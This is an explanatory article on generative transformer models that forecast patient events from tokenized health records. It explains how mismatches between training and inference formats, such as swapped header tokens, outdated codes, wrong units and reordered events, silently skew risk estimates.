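# Input Format Mismatch in Generative Clinical Forecasting: How Differences Between Training and Inference Records Degrade Predictions

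## How a generative model forecasts from a patient's record

A generative clinical forecasting model is a neural network that continues a patient's medical history. A program first converts the patient's electronic health record (EHR), in which a health system records diagnoses, tests, drugs, procedures and visits, into a sequence of symbols. The model then generates many plausible continuations of that sequence, and the share that contain a given event is an estimate of the patient's risk of that event. The network is usually a transformer, the design behind chatbots, with medical events in place of words. One trained model can estimate the risk of a stroke or a hospital readmission without training on labelled examples of either, which researchers call zero-shot prediction.

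The estimates are reliable only if the record at prediction time uses the same symbols, order, units and time marks as the training records. A difference in any of these conventions is a format mismatch. Following one patient from the raw record to the estimated risk shows how a mismatch can distort a forecast.

### From record to tokens

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman sees an internist for the first time in March 2021. The internist records type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar and prescribes metformin. A blood test puts her hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, at 8.4%. Four months later, she arrives at an emergency department.

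In the hospital's database these facts sit in separate tables as codes, numbers and timestamps. A program called a tokenizer turns them into tokens, symbols from a fixed list that is the model's whole vocabulary. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, describe such a tokenizer for Comet, a family of models with up to 1 billion parameters that the American EHR company Epic trained on the records of 118 million patients. Epic now calls these models Curiosity-0226, and Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, present a successor with 4.3 billion parameters that covers children as well as adults. Under Comet's scheme the invented record would look roughly like this (the exact bins are illustrative, and the table leaves out short time gaps within the visit):

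| In the record | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Demographic header | female; race; age 55–59; record starts 50–54 years after 1970 |
| Opening of the timeline | one marker token |
| Visit start | office visit start; internal medicine |
| Diagnosis, code E11.65 | E11; 65 |
| Laboratory result, 8.4% | hemoglobin A1c; ninth decile |
| Drug order, code A10BA02 | A10; BA; 02 |
| Visit end | office visit end |
| Four months without events | 3–6 months |
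| Next visit start | emergency visit start; emergency medicine |

These 18 tokens are her timeline so far. If a clinician wants a forecast when the patient arrives at the emergency department, all 18 go into the prompt, the part of the timeline that the model receives.

Converting a record to tokens removes much of its detail. For each laboratory test and unit, Comet's tokenizer sorts the values into ten bins with equal numbers of results and keeps only the bin, so 8.4% and 8.6% may well become the same token. Comet also leaves out vital signs, allergies and clinical notes.

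*The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of such a record as a series of events, each a triple (t, c, v) of a time, a type and a value. Events with the same time form an unordered set. A transformer of this kind reads a single sequence of tokens, so the tokenizer has to put each set in some order and also represent time. Comet represents time as a separate event, so only the "3–6 months" token represents the patient's four-month gap, and every later event is dated by the time tokens before it.

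### Training on the next token

During training the model receives real timelines and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*, write this objective as a formula. Their model, Foresight, has tokens for medical concepts that software extracts from the free text of clinical documents, and they trained versions of it on records from two London hospital trusts and an American intensive care database. For a patient with tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the quantity to maximise is

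L = Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁),

summed over all patients. At every position the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, 7,105 of them in Comet. Suppose it gives "ninth decile" a probability of 0.2 at the point where the patient's A1c result comes. That position contributes log 0.2, or about −1.6. A change in the network's weights that raises the probability to 0.4 raises the contribution to about −0.9, and training consists of a very large number of such small adjustments.

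The training objective rewards a model for learning both medical patterns, such as diabetes often preceding kidney disease, and formatting rules, such as a decile always following the name of a laboratory test. Waxler and colleagues checked how well Comet had learned the formatting rules by generating 25 one-year continuations for each of 20,000 patients and examining events that span several tokens, such as diagnosis codes. Invalid combinations were rare, and they became rarer as the models grew. A model of this kind therefore learns the conventions of its training records along with the medical patterns, and it has no separate store of medical knowledge to rely on when those conventions change.

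### From simulations to a risk

To forecast, a program gives the model the prompt and reads the probabilities for the next token. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Time tokens move a simulated clock forward. The program stops when the outcome appears or the clock passes the chosen horizon. The result is one simulation, which some papers call a rollout or a trajectory.

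One simulation is a single possible future and says little about risk, so the program runs many. If M of N simulations contain the outcome, the estimated risk is M/N. Suppose the clinician wants the chance that the invented patient will enter the hospital as an inpatient within 30 days. If 60 of 100 simulations include an inpatient admission in that period, the estimate is 60%. Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, use this ratio with 100 simulations per patient. Their model ETHOS learned from MIMIC-IV, a public research database of records from one Boston hospital, and ARES, the system they built on top of it, updates a patient's risks of death, intensive care and a long stay as new events arrive. (Simulations that end before the horizon complicate the ratio, since someone has to decide whether they count.)

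The ratio has some random error because the number of draws is finite. Renc and colleagues treat M as a binomial variable and put a 95% interval around each estimate. For 60 out of 100, the interval is about 50% to 70%.

For rare outcomes the ratio is too coarse. In *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026) give the example of an event that happens to 1 patient in 10,000. For a patient at ten times that risk, there is a more than 90% chance that none of 100 simulations will contain the event, so the estimate will usually be zero, as it is for most other patients. Their two methods instead use the probabilities that the model already computes. REACH blocks the outcome token during sampling but records the probability pₜ that it would have come next at each step t. The risk for one simulation is then 1 − Π(1 − pₜ), and the final estimate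 is the average over simulations. SCOPE, a simpler method, adds up the pₜ in ordinary simulations. Across 11 outcomes in two hospital datasets, the two methods matched the accuracy of 100 ordinary simulations with 2.5 to 3.4 times fewer generated tokens at the median, and with more than 80 times fewer for the rarest outcomes.

Solo and colleagues prove that both estimators are unbiased, but only for the model's own probability of the outcome given the prompt. The binomial interval also describes uncertainty only about that probability. If the prompt misdescribes the patient, running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 will produce a narrower interval around the wrong number.

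Other models work differently. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) present Delphi-2M in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. The model attaches an age to every diagnosis and outputs daily rates for more than 1,000 diseases, as well as the waiting time to the next event. They trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large research cohort, and tested it without changes on 1.9 million people in Danish registries. Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2025) present DT-GPT in *Large language models forecast patient health trajectories enabling digital twins*. DT-GPT is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads the record as text, so it needs no special vocabulary. It forecasts clinical measurements such as hemoglobin by averaging 30 generated trajectories.

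### A definition of format mismatch

Let r stand for the content of a patient's record: the diagnoses, measurements and treatments, with their times. Let f be everything that turns r into tokens, including the coding conventions, the value bins, the ordering rules and the cut at the moment of prediction. The developers train with one version of f, and the model learns

P(future | f_train(r)).

At inference a possibly different version writes the prompt, and the program requests

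P(future | f_infer(r)).

A format mismatch exists when the two functions write the same r differently. (Some tokenizers involve chance. Comet's puts diagnoses with the same date in random order, so a single record has several correct written forms, and a mismatch then means that the two versions produce different distributions of forms.)

The model receives only the token sequence x, not r, so its forecast is at best an estimate for the kind of training patient whose record f_train encoded as x. Suppose f_infer places the invented patient's A1c of 8.4% in the fifth decile because someone recomputed the bins at a diabetes clinic, where high values are common. The model will then forecast for a woman whose A1c was in the middle of the training range, and even an excellent forecast for that woman may not fit this patient.

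For one patient the size of the error is

Δ(r) = p(f_infer(r)) − p(f_train(r)),

where p is the estimated risk. If the correct prompt gives 60% and the faulty one 45%, the mismatch has moved the forecast by 15 percentage points. The same r appears in both terms, so nothing about the patient can explain the difference. Measuring Δ takes an experiment that writes the same records in both ways and runs them through the same trained model.

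Most research on tokenization aims to help developers choose a format before training. *Representation Before Training* (2026), for example, compares formats using the same training recipe. It finds that a single fused token for a test and its decile gives better average performance than two separate tokens in all eight families of outcomes, with statistically significant gains in six. Each model in such a comparison receives prompts in the format it learned, so the gap between two formats does not measure what happens when a model trained on one receives the other. Developers fix these choices at pretraining, and every later use inherits them, as *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

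Different versions of f arise easily, even within one company. Comet puts the token that opens the timeline after the demographic header and sorts laboratory values into 10 bins, while Curiosity-0826-4B puts that token first and uses 30 bins. Each model works with its own tokenizer, but a prompt in one model's format would be malformed for the other.

### Population shift

Under population shift, f stays the same but the patients or their care differ. A model trained on adults in primary care may do badly in an intensive care unit even if both places write their records the same way.

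*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) makes a similar distinction, where Z is a patient's true anatomy and X is the image of it. Population shift is a change in P(Z), such as an older group of patients. Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), such as a new scanner that produces a different image of the same body. A later survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), describes acquisition shift as a change in the mapping x = f(z). This is nearly the definition of format mismatch if the record's content replaces the anatomy and the tokens replace the image.

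It is useful to keep the two apart because they call for different repairs. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data are distributed differently and try importance weighting, a standard correction that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. It barely helps, because the second hospital uses different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient. The correct repair was to calibrate the measurements. Similarly, reweighting training patients will not repair a prompt with the wrong deciles.

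Their framework also includes a case in which patients and illness stay the same while the written record changes. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the ICD-10 system until April 2020, and earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. In the terms used here, f changed that month. The pandemic was also changing the patients and their care at the time, and this kind of overlap is normal. Renc and colleagues warn that ETHOS could give misleading risks at another hospital because of differences in documentation practices, case mix and care protocols. The first of these belongs to f and the other two to the population. A fall in accuracy at a new site reflects all three, and is not enough on its own to tell how much each contributed.

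### Rare inputs and impossible ones

Most patients' records give the model an exact sequence it has never seen, and a model that generalises can cope with this, so novelty alone does not identify a format mismatch. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested whether models with ETHOS-style tokens had memorised individual patients. In one test, they prompted the model with the shortest opening stretch of each patient's timeline that matched no other trajectory in the training data, and they describe these prompts as deliberately short.

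It is more useful to ask whether f_train could have produced the pattern at all. A first diagnosis of asthma at 85 is rare, but the training data probably contain some cases and many similar ones. The estimate may be poor, but more data should improve it. By contrast, the training tokenizer never produces a decile token without a laboratory test before it, so adding patients from the same pipeline would not train the model to handle one. Castro and colleagues make the general point for imaging that performance is not guaranteed on kinds of variation missing from the training environment. The output then depends on how the network extrapolates. It may hardly change or change a lot, and finding out requires an experiment.

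### Why the failure is silent

A generative model still produces a forecast when a patient's record is in the wrong format, whereas ordinary software often stops with an error. At every step the model outputs probabilities that add up to 1 over its vocabulary, whatever the prompt contained, so there is always a next token to draw. The simulated records will mostly follow the format of the training records, with complete diagnosis codes and visits that start and end. The fraction of simulations in which an outcome occurs is always between 0 and 1, so it looks like any other risk estimate.

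Errors are hardest to notice when every token is valid and the whole prompt is ordinary. ETHOS writes a patient's age with two of the decile tokens that it also uses for laboratory values, so age 46 becomes the fifth decile followed by the seventh. If a faulty pipeline reversed the pair, the prompt would describe a patient of 64. The training data include many patients of that age, so ETHOS would produce a forecast that is sensible for a 64-year-old. An automatic check for strange inputs might catch a decile token with no test before it, but this prompt would contain nothing unusual to detect. This example is based on the tokenizer's design and does not show how often such errors happen in practice.

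Later events are slow to reveal the error. Castro and colleagues point out that performance is hard to assess in deployment because the data arrive without the true answers. Checking a forecast of two-year risk takes two years. Even then, one patient's outcome is weak evidence, because a correct model can forecast a 60% risk for someone who stays well. The error is visible only across many patients, as poor calibration, which means that predicted risks don't match observed frequencies. The average predicted risk can still be correct if the faulty pipeline raises some patients' risks and lowers others'.

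## Headers, patient boundaries and the order of events

A prompt can contain the correct codes and values and still be malformed if its tokens are in the wrong places. The tokenizer's placement rules cover the demographic header, the opening and closing of visits, and the order of events that share a timestamp. Developers also usually pack several patients into one training sequence, whereas a prompt contains only one patient.

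### What the header holds

Comet's header holds sex, race, age at the first visit and the number of years from 1970 to the start of the record. The start token comes after the header, whereas Curiosity-0826-4B puts the start token first. (Waxler and colleagues list the header's tokens but do not explicitly say that they appear in that order.) *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) describes models trained on data from three hospital sources, with sequences that begin with the start token, then age, sex, race, ethnicity and admission type, in that order. Each hospitalization has its own sequence in those models, so a patient with three admissions has three headers, while Comet uses one header for the whole record.

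Some facts that look like demographics belong in the timeline. For Curiosity-0826-4B, which covers newborns, Nagarathnam and colleagues put birth, gestational age and birth weight at the moment of birth, because a child's record can contain events from before the birth.

No reason is given for the start token's different position in the two Epic models. The models also differ in size, data and vocabulary, so comparing their accuracy cannot isolate the effect of moving the token. If a pipeline put Comet's start token first, the prompt would contain two transitions that never occurred in training, one from the start token to the patient's sex and one from the last demographic token straight to a visit. The effect may well be small, since all the facts are still present and the forecast usually begins many tokens later.

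### A 52-year-old whose record begins in 2012

The age and year tokens are more worrying, because only position seems to distinguish an age from a year in Comet. Its vocabulary has a single set of 24 tokens for "age and years since 1970", each covering five years. They span 120 years, which is also Comet's upper age limit, so the same tokens appear to serve both purposes. The list of changes in Curiosity-0826-4B supports this reading, because it includes separate vocabularies for age and starting year.

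For a 52-year-old whose record begins in 2012, 42 years after 1970, the correct header has the 50–54 token for age and the 40–44 token for year. If a pipeline swaps them, the header describes someone aged 40–44 whose record begins between 2020 and 2024. As with ETHOS's reversed age tokens, the result still describes an ordinary patient.

The error also carries forward. By 2022 the real patient is 62. If the model adds ten elapsed years to the swapped header, the patient is in their early fifties and the date is between 2030 and 2034, after Comet's training data end in April 2025.

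A range check would catch some of these swaps. Comet's records all begin between January 2012 and April 2025, or 42 to 55 years after 1970, so only four of the 24 tokens can occur as a starting year. Swapping the tokens of a 30-year-old would give a record that begins in 2000–2004, earlier than any record in the training data. But the check would miss swaps for patients aged 40 to 59, because their age tokens are also valid starting years.

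This effect is inferred from the design and was not measured. A long record would probably reduce it, because diagnoses and drugs typical of people in their sixties also indicate age. A new patient with only a few recorded events would be more affected.

Misunderstanding which age the header holds is a more ordinary mistake than a bug that swaps two tokens, but it could do similar harm. Comet's header holds the age at the first visit, while the federated models' header holds the age at the current admission. A developer used to the latter might write "60–64" for this patient in 2022. The ten years of time tokens that follow would then imply an age of 70–74. Separate vocabularies, as in Curiosity-0826-4B, prevent an age from being read as a year, but they do not prevent this mistake.

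### How visits open and close

Comet opens each visit with a start token for one of 113 visit types, followed by a token for the department's specialty and, if recorded, tokens for the chief complaint and its location on the body. These tokens are always consecutive. The visit's events come next, and an end token of the same type closes the visit. Visits can overlap, in which case each start or end token appears at the time that visit starts or ends.

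That flexibility makes a missing end token hard to notice. If a pipeline loses the end of last year's office visit, the visit appears still open in the prompt, which the tokenizer's rules allow. The end token also determines length-of-stay forecasts, which Waxler and colleagues make by running 20 simulations and taking the median time until the token appears.

Nagarathnam and colleagues lengthened their model's context window with YaRN, a technique that rescales the information about token positions. YaRN had worked on smaller models, but it led the 4.3-billion-parameter model to omit visit-end tokens as prompts grew long. Because visits no longer closed properly, performance fell on tasks such as length of stay. The fault came from training rather than a malformed prompt, and they returned to the original position encoding, which preserved the visit structure better.

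A valid header can also be misleading. In Comet's data, 32% of visits have a chief complaint. If a hospital's pipeline never supplies complaints, the training tokenizer could still have produced each header, but every visit will resemble the 68% without a complaint.

In Curiosity-0826-4B's training data, an end-of-sequence token follows the last medical event only for patients with a recorded death. Other patients' records end with their last event or with tokens for time without events. A pipeline that added the end-of-sequence token to every prompt would give living patients a token that appears in training only after a recorded death.

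### Events with the same timestamp

Laboratory panels, vital signs and lists of diagnoses often arrive with one timestamp. A set of m such events can be listed in m! orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten results. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model can learn a false temporal or causal relationship from the order. In their example, the model treats a systolic blood pressure as the cause of the diastolic reading from the same moment because the systolic reading is listed first.

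*PromptEHR* (2022), which generates synthetic health records, attributes the weaker results of a model without its prompt design to confusion over the order of events within a visit. This explanation is an interpretation of differences between models, and the paper did not test the effect of order alone.

Developers have three main options, and they leave a model exposed to different degrees.

Comet's tokenizer shuffles same-date diagnoses, so the same combinations appear in many orders during training and the order carries little information for the model to learn. If the inference pipeline sorts the diagnoses alphabetically, the distribution of orders no longer matches training, but the training tokenizer could still have produced each prompt. The forecast may vary somewhat with the order, and running the same patient with several shuffles would measure by how much.

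**Fixed order.** *PRISM* (2025), a transformer for structured clinical events, sorts events by time, then by category (admission, general observations, laboratory tests, microbiology, diagnoses, discharge) and then alphabetically. The paper acknowledges that the order of simultaneous events is arbitrary and can look like a progression that never happened. A model can also learn to read information from a fixed order. If glucose, potassium and sodium results share a timestamp, potassium always comes between the other two, so a sodium result directly after glucose means that there was no potassium result at that time. Similarly, a step back in the alphabet within one category means that time has moved on. Both conclusions are wrong if the inference pipeline writes results in the order they arrived, so a model trained on a fixed order is the most exposed to this mismatch.

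Some models combine all events at one timestamp into a single input. This avoids errors in ordering those events, but Zhu and colleagues point out that merging loses information, often including each event's values.

Smaller measures remove part of the problem. Fusing a laboratory test and its value into one token prevents the two from appearing in the wrong order, though separate tests at the same moment still have to be put in some order. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* compares time schemes, including one that uses the patient's age in days as each token's position number. All events on one day then share a position, and their order affects the network only because each token can draw on those before it.

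In a few places, the order of events has clinical meaning. When a patient reports some drugs and a doctor orders others at the same moment, Curiosity-0826-4B's tokenizer writes the reported drugs first and then a flag marking the preceding drugs as patient-reported. Suppose a patient reports metformin and lisinopril, and the doctor orders atorvastatin. If the pipeline puts atorvastatin before the flag, the prompt marks this new prescription as a drug the patient was already taking, even though every token is correct.

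All of this is inferred from the designs. An experimenter could easily test it by reordering the simultaneous events in a prompt and running the same model again.

Random order also raises the training loss, the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that came next. When m different events are shuffled, all m! orders are equally likely, so even a perfect model can't predict which one will appear. This adds log(m!) to the loss, spread over the events' tokens. For five different diagnoses on one date, that is log 120, or about 4.8. A fixed order removes this penalty, but the resulting drop in loss doesn't mean the model has become better at medicine.

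### Several patients in one window

Models train on fixed-length windows of tokens, and most patients' timelines are much shorter than a window, so developers pack several patients into each one to avoid wasting computation. Comet's windows hold 8,192 tokens and its average patient has about 1,278, so one window fits roughly six average records. Only a separation token divides one patient's record from the next, which Waxler and colleagues found sufficient for training.

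At inference the prompt contains one patient's record, but a packed training window can contain several. A transformer predicts each token by giving different weights to the tokens before it, a mechanism called attention, so in a packed window its predictions for one patient can depend on another patient's history. Developers can prevent this with a mask that sets attention across patient boundaries to zero. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* uses such a mask in its 32,768-token training batches, whereas ETHOS trains on one long stream of patients without one.

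Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) examined whether the difference matters in *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*. They used ETHOS's tokenizer and trained models of about 50 million parameters, with 2,048-token windows, on the Boston hospital records in MIMIC-IV. The median patient had 338 tokens, about a sixth of a window.

The baseline model, Global Stream, joins all patients' records end to end and samples windows from the result. Attention measurements showed that tokens just after a patient boundary gave substantial weight to the preceding patients' records, so the model was using unrelated people's histories as context.

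A stream has another effect, which masking leaves in place. Patients with long records supply more of the training. The researchers controlled this with an exponent α. If patient i offers Mᵢ tokens to predict, that patient's intended share of training is

πᵢ = Mᵢ^α / Σⱼ Mⱼ^α.

At α = 1, a patient with 10,000 such tokens receives 100 times as much weight as a patient with 100. At α = 0.8 the ratio is about 40, and at α = 0 both patients receive the same weight.

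They tried three ways of applying these weights, all with masks. Patient Sampling puts one patient's record in each window and leaves the remaining space empty. Recursive Patient Sampling fills that space with pieces of other records. Ordered Global Stream sorts the records by length and joins them end to end, so neighbouring records have similar lengths and weights. It then samples windows according to the average weight of their tokens.

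Each model used 20 simulations per case to forecast four outcomes: death in hospital, death in intensive care, admission to intensive care and readmission to intensive care. The table gives averages over the four outcomes and five training runs with different random seeds. AUROC is the chance that a random patient with the outcome ranks above a random patient without it. AUPRC summarises precision and recall, with more emphasis on finding uncommon outcomes. F1 combines precision and recall at one cut-off, here a predicted risk of 50%.

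| Training windows | α | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Stream | none | 0.420 | 0.844 | 0.486 |
| Global Stream with mask | none | 0.430 | 0.845 | 0.492 |
| Patient Sampling | 0.70 | 0.419 | 0.839 | 0.481 |
| Recursive Patient Sampling | 0.85 | 0.439 | 0.847 | 0.492 |
| Ordered Global Stream | 0.80 | 0.459 | 0.849 | 0.499 |

Masking alone improved every measure slightly. The F1 gain of 0.010 was smaller than the standard deviation between seeds (about 0.016), so it could be due to chance. Without the mask, the model attended substantially to other patients' records, but removing that attention changed the forecasts very little. This may be because a random patient's history doesn't help predict the next patient's, so training already reduces its influence.

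Ordered Global Stream did best, with relative gains over Global Stream of 9.3% in F1, 2.7% in AUPRC, 3.7% in balanced accuracy and 0.6% in AUROC. Masking accounts for only about a quarter of the F1 gain, and the rest came with the new weights and ordering. F1 rose much more than AUROC, which suggests that the new model ranked patients much the same way but put more of those who had the outcome above the 50% cut-off. That cut-off is hard to reach when only about 2% of the hospital cases end in death.

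The result for Patient Sampling is awkward for anyone who blames mixed windows. Its training windows look most like a real prompt, with one patient and nothing else, and yet it did no better than the baseline. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean. Empty space in a window provides nothing to predict, and all methods had the same number of training steps.)

An earlier workshop paper, *Pretraining EHR Foundation Models with Patient-Aware Sampling* (2026), reported a similar result. Placidi, Liu and colleagues cut each record into consecutive single-patient windows. Average AUROC over two intensive care tasks in two versions of MIMIC-IV was 0.756 with this method, compared with 0.787 with Global Stream. They concluded that preserving patient boundaries is not enough. Their version of Patient Sampling reached 0.792, but the later study, which used different training settings and five seeds, did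 not find an advantage of that size.

Placidi and colleagues also compared Ordered Global Stream with the masked stream in four more settings, including intensive care records from many American hospitals and surgical records from Seoul. On average, Ordered Global Stream raised F1 by 8.2%, AUROC by 2.0% and AUPRC by 2.3%. Each comparison used only one seed, and not every task improved. In the American data, F1 for readmission to intensive care fell from 0.411 to 0.343. The whole study used a single model architecture.

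This study changes how the model is trained, so, like the comparisons of token formats described earlier, it does not measure the effect of changing a trained model's prompt. One could measure that effect by taking the unmasked Global Stream model and placing another patient's record before each patient's own, as in training. If the forecasts stayed the same or got worse, the single-patient prompt would not be harming them.

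### When a lower loss means better forecasts

Developers usually monitor training with validation loss, the next-token loss on patients held out of training. Placidi and colleagues found that this loss was a poor guide to the best α. It was lowest at α = 1 for all three of their methods. With Ordered Global Stream, raising α from 0.8 to 1 lowered the loss from 0.861 to 0.858, but AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.834 and AUPRC from 0.505 to 0.481.

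Waxler and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They tested their three Comet models and several checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) on predicting diabetes complications, hospital readmission and the events of a single visit. As training loss fell, scores rose along a smooth S-shaped curve. They recommend pretraining loss as a proxy for performance on clinical tasks.

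Both findings can hold because the two groups varied different things. The Comet models differed in size and amount of training but learned from the same kind of data in the same format, so a lower loss generally reflects a better model of the same records. Placidi and colleagues kept the model size fixed and changed how much each patient counted in training, but did not change how patients were weighted in the validation loss.

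This validation method favours long records because its windows came from a joined stream, in which a patient with ten times as many tokens has ten times the influence. At α = 1 the training weights match the validation weights, so a low loss is expected. The clinical tasks draw more on shorter records. In MIMIC-IV, most tokens belong to records of around 10,000 tokens, but cases for predicting hospital death or readmission to intensive care are most common in records of around 1,000.

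Validation loss averaged over tokens can improve while the model gets worse on some records. Suppose the validation data consist of one record with 9,000 tokens and another with 1,000. A change in training lowers the loss by 0.02 on the long record and raises it by 0.05 on the short one. The average loss then changes by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.05 = −0.013. Similarly, the loss within a record can improve while predictions of deaths and admissions get worse, because routine laboratory results far outnumber these events.

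Over the full range of α, lower loss mostly went with better performance. With Ordered Global Stream at α = 0, for example, the loss was 0.931 and AUPRC only 0.431. Loss and performance disagreed where the differences in loss were tiny. These sweeps used a single seed, and the AUROC of 0.861 at α = 0.8 is higher than the 0.847 at 0.75 and the 0.845 at 0.85, so part of that peak is probably luck. There is good evidence that loss can't rank closely matched models trained with different weights, but weaker evidence that α = 1 is harmful.

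Losses are even harder to compare across formats. Nagarathnam and colleagues state that loss is not comparable across tokenization schemes, and they repeated their scaling analysis for Curiosity-0826-4B instead of reusing the earlier one. For example, a tokenizer that sorted the shuffled diagnoses would lower the loss because the model would no longer have to predict a random order that has no medical meaning.

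Validation loss cannot detect a malformed prompt, because the training tokenizer also produces the validation records. If a hospital's pipeline swapped every patient's age and starting year in its prompts, the validation loss would stay the same.

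## Medical codes, units and laboratory values

Hospitals record diagnoses, drugs and test results in different coding systems and units, so software has to translate each entry before a tokenizer can convert it into tokens. The invented patient's diagnosis, drug order and blood test show where that translation can differ between training and prediction.

### Diagnoses

Software maps the internist's entry to a code in ICD-10-CM, the American version of the international catalogue of diagnoses. Comet's tokenizer then splits the code into up to three tokens, made up of characters 1–3, 4–5 and 6–7. In the patient's code, E11.65, "E11" stands for type 2 diabetes and "65" for high blood sugar. Comet uses only 2,429 tokens for all diagnoses, which suggests that different categories share endings and that the meaning of "65" depends on the token before it.

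The mapping fails when a clinic uses a local code that the software doesn't recognise. The software then drops the diagnosis or replaces it with a token for unknown codes. This patient's metformin and high A1c still suggest diabetes, so the loss may not matter much. But asthma without current treatment might not show up anywhere else in the record.

Code versions change too. In October 2020, N18.30, N18.31 and N18.32 replaced N18.3, the code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease. Comet's rules would split N18.3 into N18 and 3, and N18.31, the new code for stage 3a, into N18 and 31. Comet's training data run from 2012 to April 2025, so they probably contain both forms. A model trained only on older records would have had no examples of 31 after N18. Conversely, a pipeline with an outdated code table would write new diagnoses in a form that hospitals stopped using years ago.

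Zhou, Catic and colleagues (2026), in *From Statistical Fidelity to Clinical Consistency*, warn that when codes are split, a model can recombine the pieces into codes that don't exist. Their model Coogee, which generates synthetic patient records, instead has one token for each of nearly 32,000 clinical concepts. But whole-code tokenizers handle new codes at inference less well. If a future edition adds a subtype of E11, a split tokenizer can still encode the E11 part, whereas a whole-code tokenizer has no token for the diagnosis. Comet rarely generated invalid codes, so splitting seems a reasonable choice for a large model.

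### Drugs and procedures

The metformin order goes through a similar process. Hospital systems usually store a product name or number, which software maps to the international ATC classification of drugs. Comet then splits the ATC code into three tokens.

ATC classifies drugs partly by use, so one substance can have several codes. Low-dose aspirin for preventing blood clots is B01AC06, while aspirin for pain is N02BA01. If a hospital's mapping table assigns N02BA01 to all aspirin, a patient with heart disease who takes it to prevent clots appears to be taking a painkiller.

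Curiosity-0826-4B adds three tokens to each medication order, one for route and form, one for dose and strength, and one for frequency and quantity. Nagarathnam and colleagues number the combinations separately for each ATC code, in order of how often they occur. Suppose 500 mg is the most common metformin dose in the training data and 1,000 mg is the second most common. If someone rebuilds the list from the records of a hospital where 1,000 mg is more common, every 500 mg order gets the token that meant 1,000 mg in training, and vice versa.

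Spelling can also matter. The tokenizer replaces combinations that occur fewer than 10,000 times with a null value, and the developers did only minor cleaning of the text. If a hospital writes "tab" where the training data have "tablet", the model's input might therefore lack the dosage form for every tablet the hospital orders.

Published descriptions of Comet's tokenizer disagree about how many procedures it covers. Waxler and colleagues report tokens for the 1,500 most common procedures, but Nagarathnam and colleagues, writing later, say the limit was 10,000. The 1,500 figure fits the vocabulary, because with it the published categories add up to exactly 7,105 tokens. A tokenizer rebuilt from the later description would produce procedure codes that Comet has no tokens for.

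### Rare codes and the unknown token

Developers leave rare codes out of the vocabulary because a model can't learn much from a few examples. The 1,000 laboratory tests in Comet's vocabulary cover more than 99% of numeric results, and the 1,500 procedures cover 97.3% of procedure events. A tokenizer can drop the remaining events or replace them with a general token. For example, Curiosity-0826-4B uses "Other" for rare text results, such as an unusual description of a urine sample, and a separate token for missing results.

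The inference pipeline has to handle codes outside the vocabulary the same way as the training pipeline, either dropping them or replacing them with an unknown token. Comet's vocabulary includes an unknown token, and the model can learn its meaning only from where it appears in training. If the token replaced rare codes, the model learns what usually happens to patients with a rare entry. If a hospital's ordinary glucose test then has no mapping at inference, a patient with 40 glucose results would appear to have 40 rare findings. If the training pipeline dropped rare codes instead, the token never appeared in training, and its effect on a forecast would be arbitrary.

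If a laboratory test is unmapped and its name and value have separate tokens, the pipeline must remove both. If it removes only the name, the leftover decile follows some other event. A fused token avoids this problem because removing it removes both the name and the value.

### Creatinine in the wrong unit

A laboratory result goes through more steps than a diagnosis does. Software maps the local test name to a code in LOINC, the standard catalogue of laboratory tests, and reads the unit. The tokenizer then looks up the bin boundaries for that test and unit, finds the bin that contains the value, and outputs tokens for the test and the bin. Both Epic tokenizers use the unit to choose the boundaries but leave it out of the tokens.

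This is sensible when the units are correct. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A level of 1.4 mg/dL equals about 124 µmol/L (the conversion factor is 88.4). Each unit has its own bin boundaries, so both versions of the result should fall in about the same bin if the patients measured in each unit are similar.

If the unit is missing and the software treats the value as mg/dL, the tokenizer compares 124 with boundaries meant for values around 1 and assigns it to the top bin. The same happens if a hospital maps its test to the LOINC code for creatinine in mass units without converting the numbers. The table shows the effect on three patients, with bins numbered from lowest to highest. The percentiles are illustrative assumptions, and the bins follow from each tokenizer's published rules.

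| True creatinine | Assumed percentile in training | Comet bin, correct → misread | Curiosity-0826-4B bin, correct → misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 mg/dL (71 µmol/L) | 45th | 5 → 10 | 15 → 30 |
| 1.4 mg/dL (124 µmol/L) | 88th | 9 → 10 | 21 → 30 |
| 6.0 mg/dL (530 µmol/L) | 99th | 10 → 10 | 26 → 30 |

The healthiest patient's result moves the most bins, and all three patients end up with the same token, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. In Comet, the result of 1.4 mg/dL moves by only one bin, because the top bin holds a tenth of all results, including many moderately high ones. In Curiosity-0826-4B, the top bin holds only the highest 0.1%, so the prompt describes a patient with extreme kidney failure. Finer bins describe real extremes better but make this error look more severe.

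The opposite mistake can hide kidney disease. If the software treats 1.4 mg/dL as 1.4 µmol/L, the result falls in the lowest bin and the patient's kidneys appear to work unusually well.

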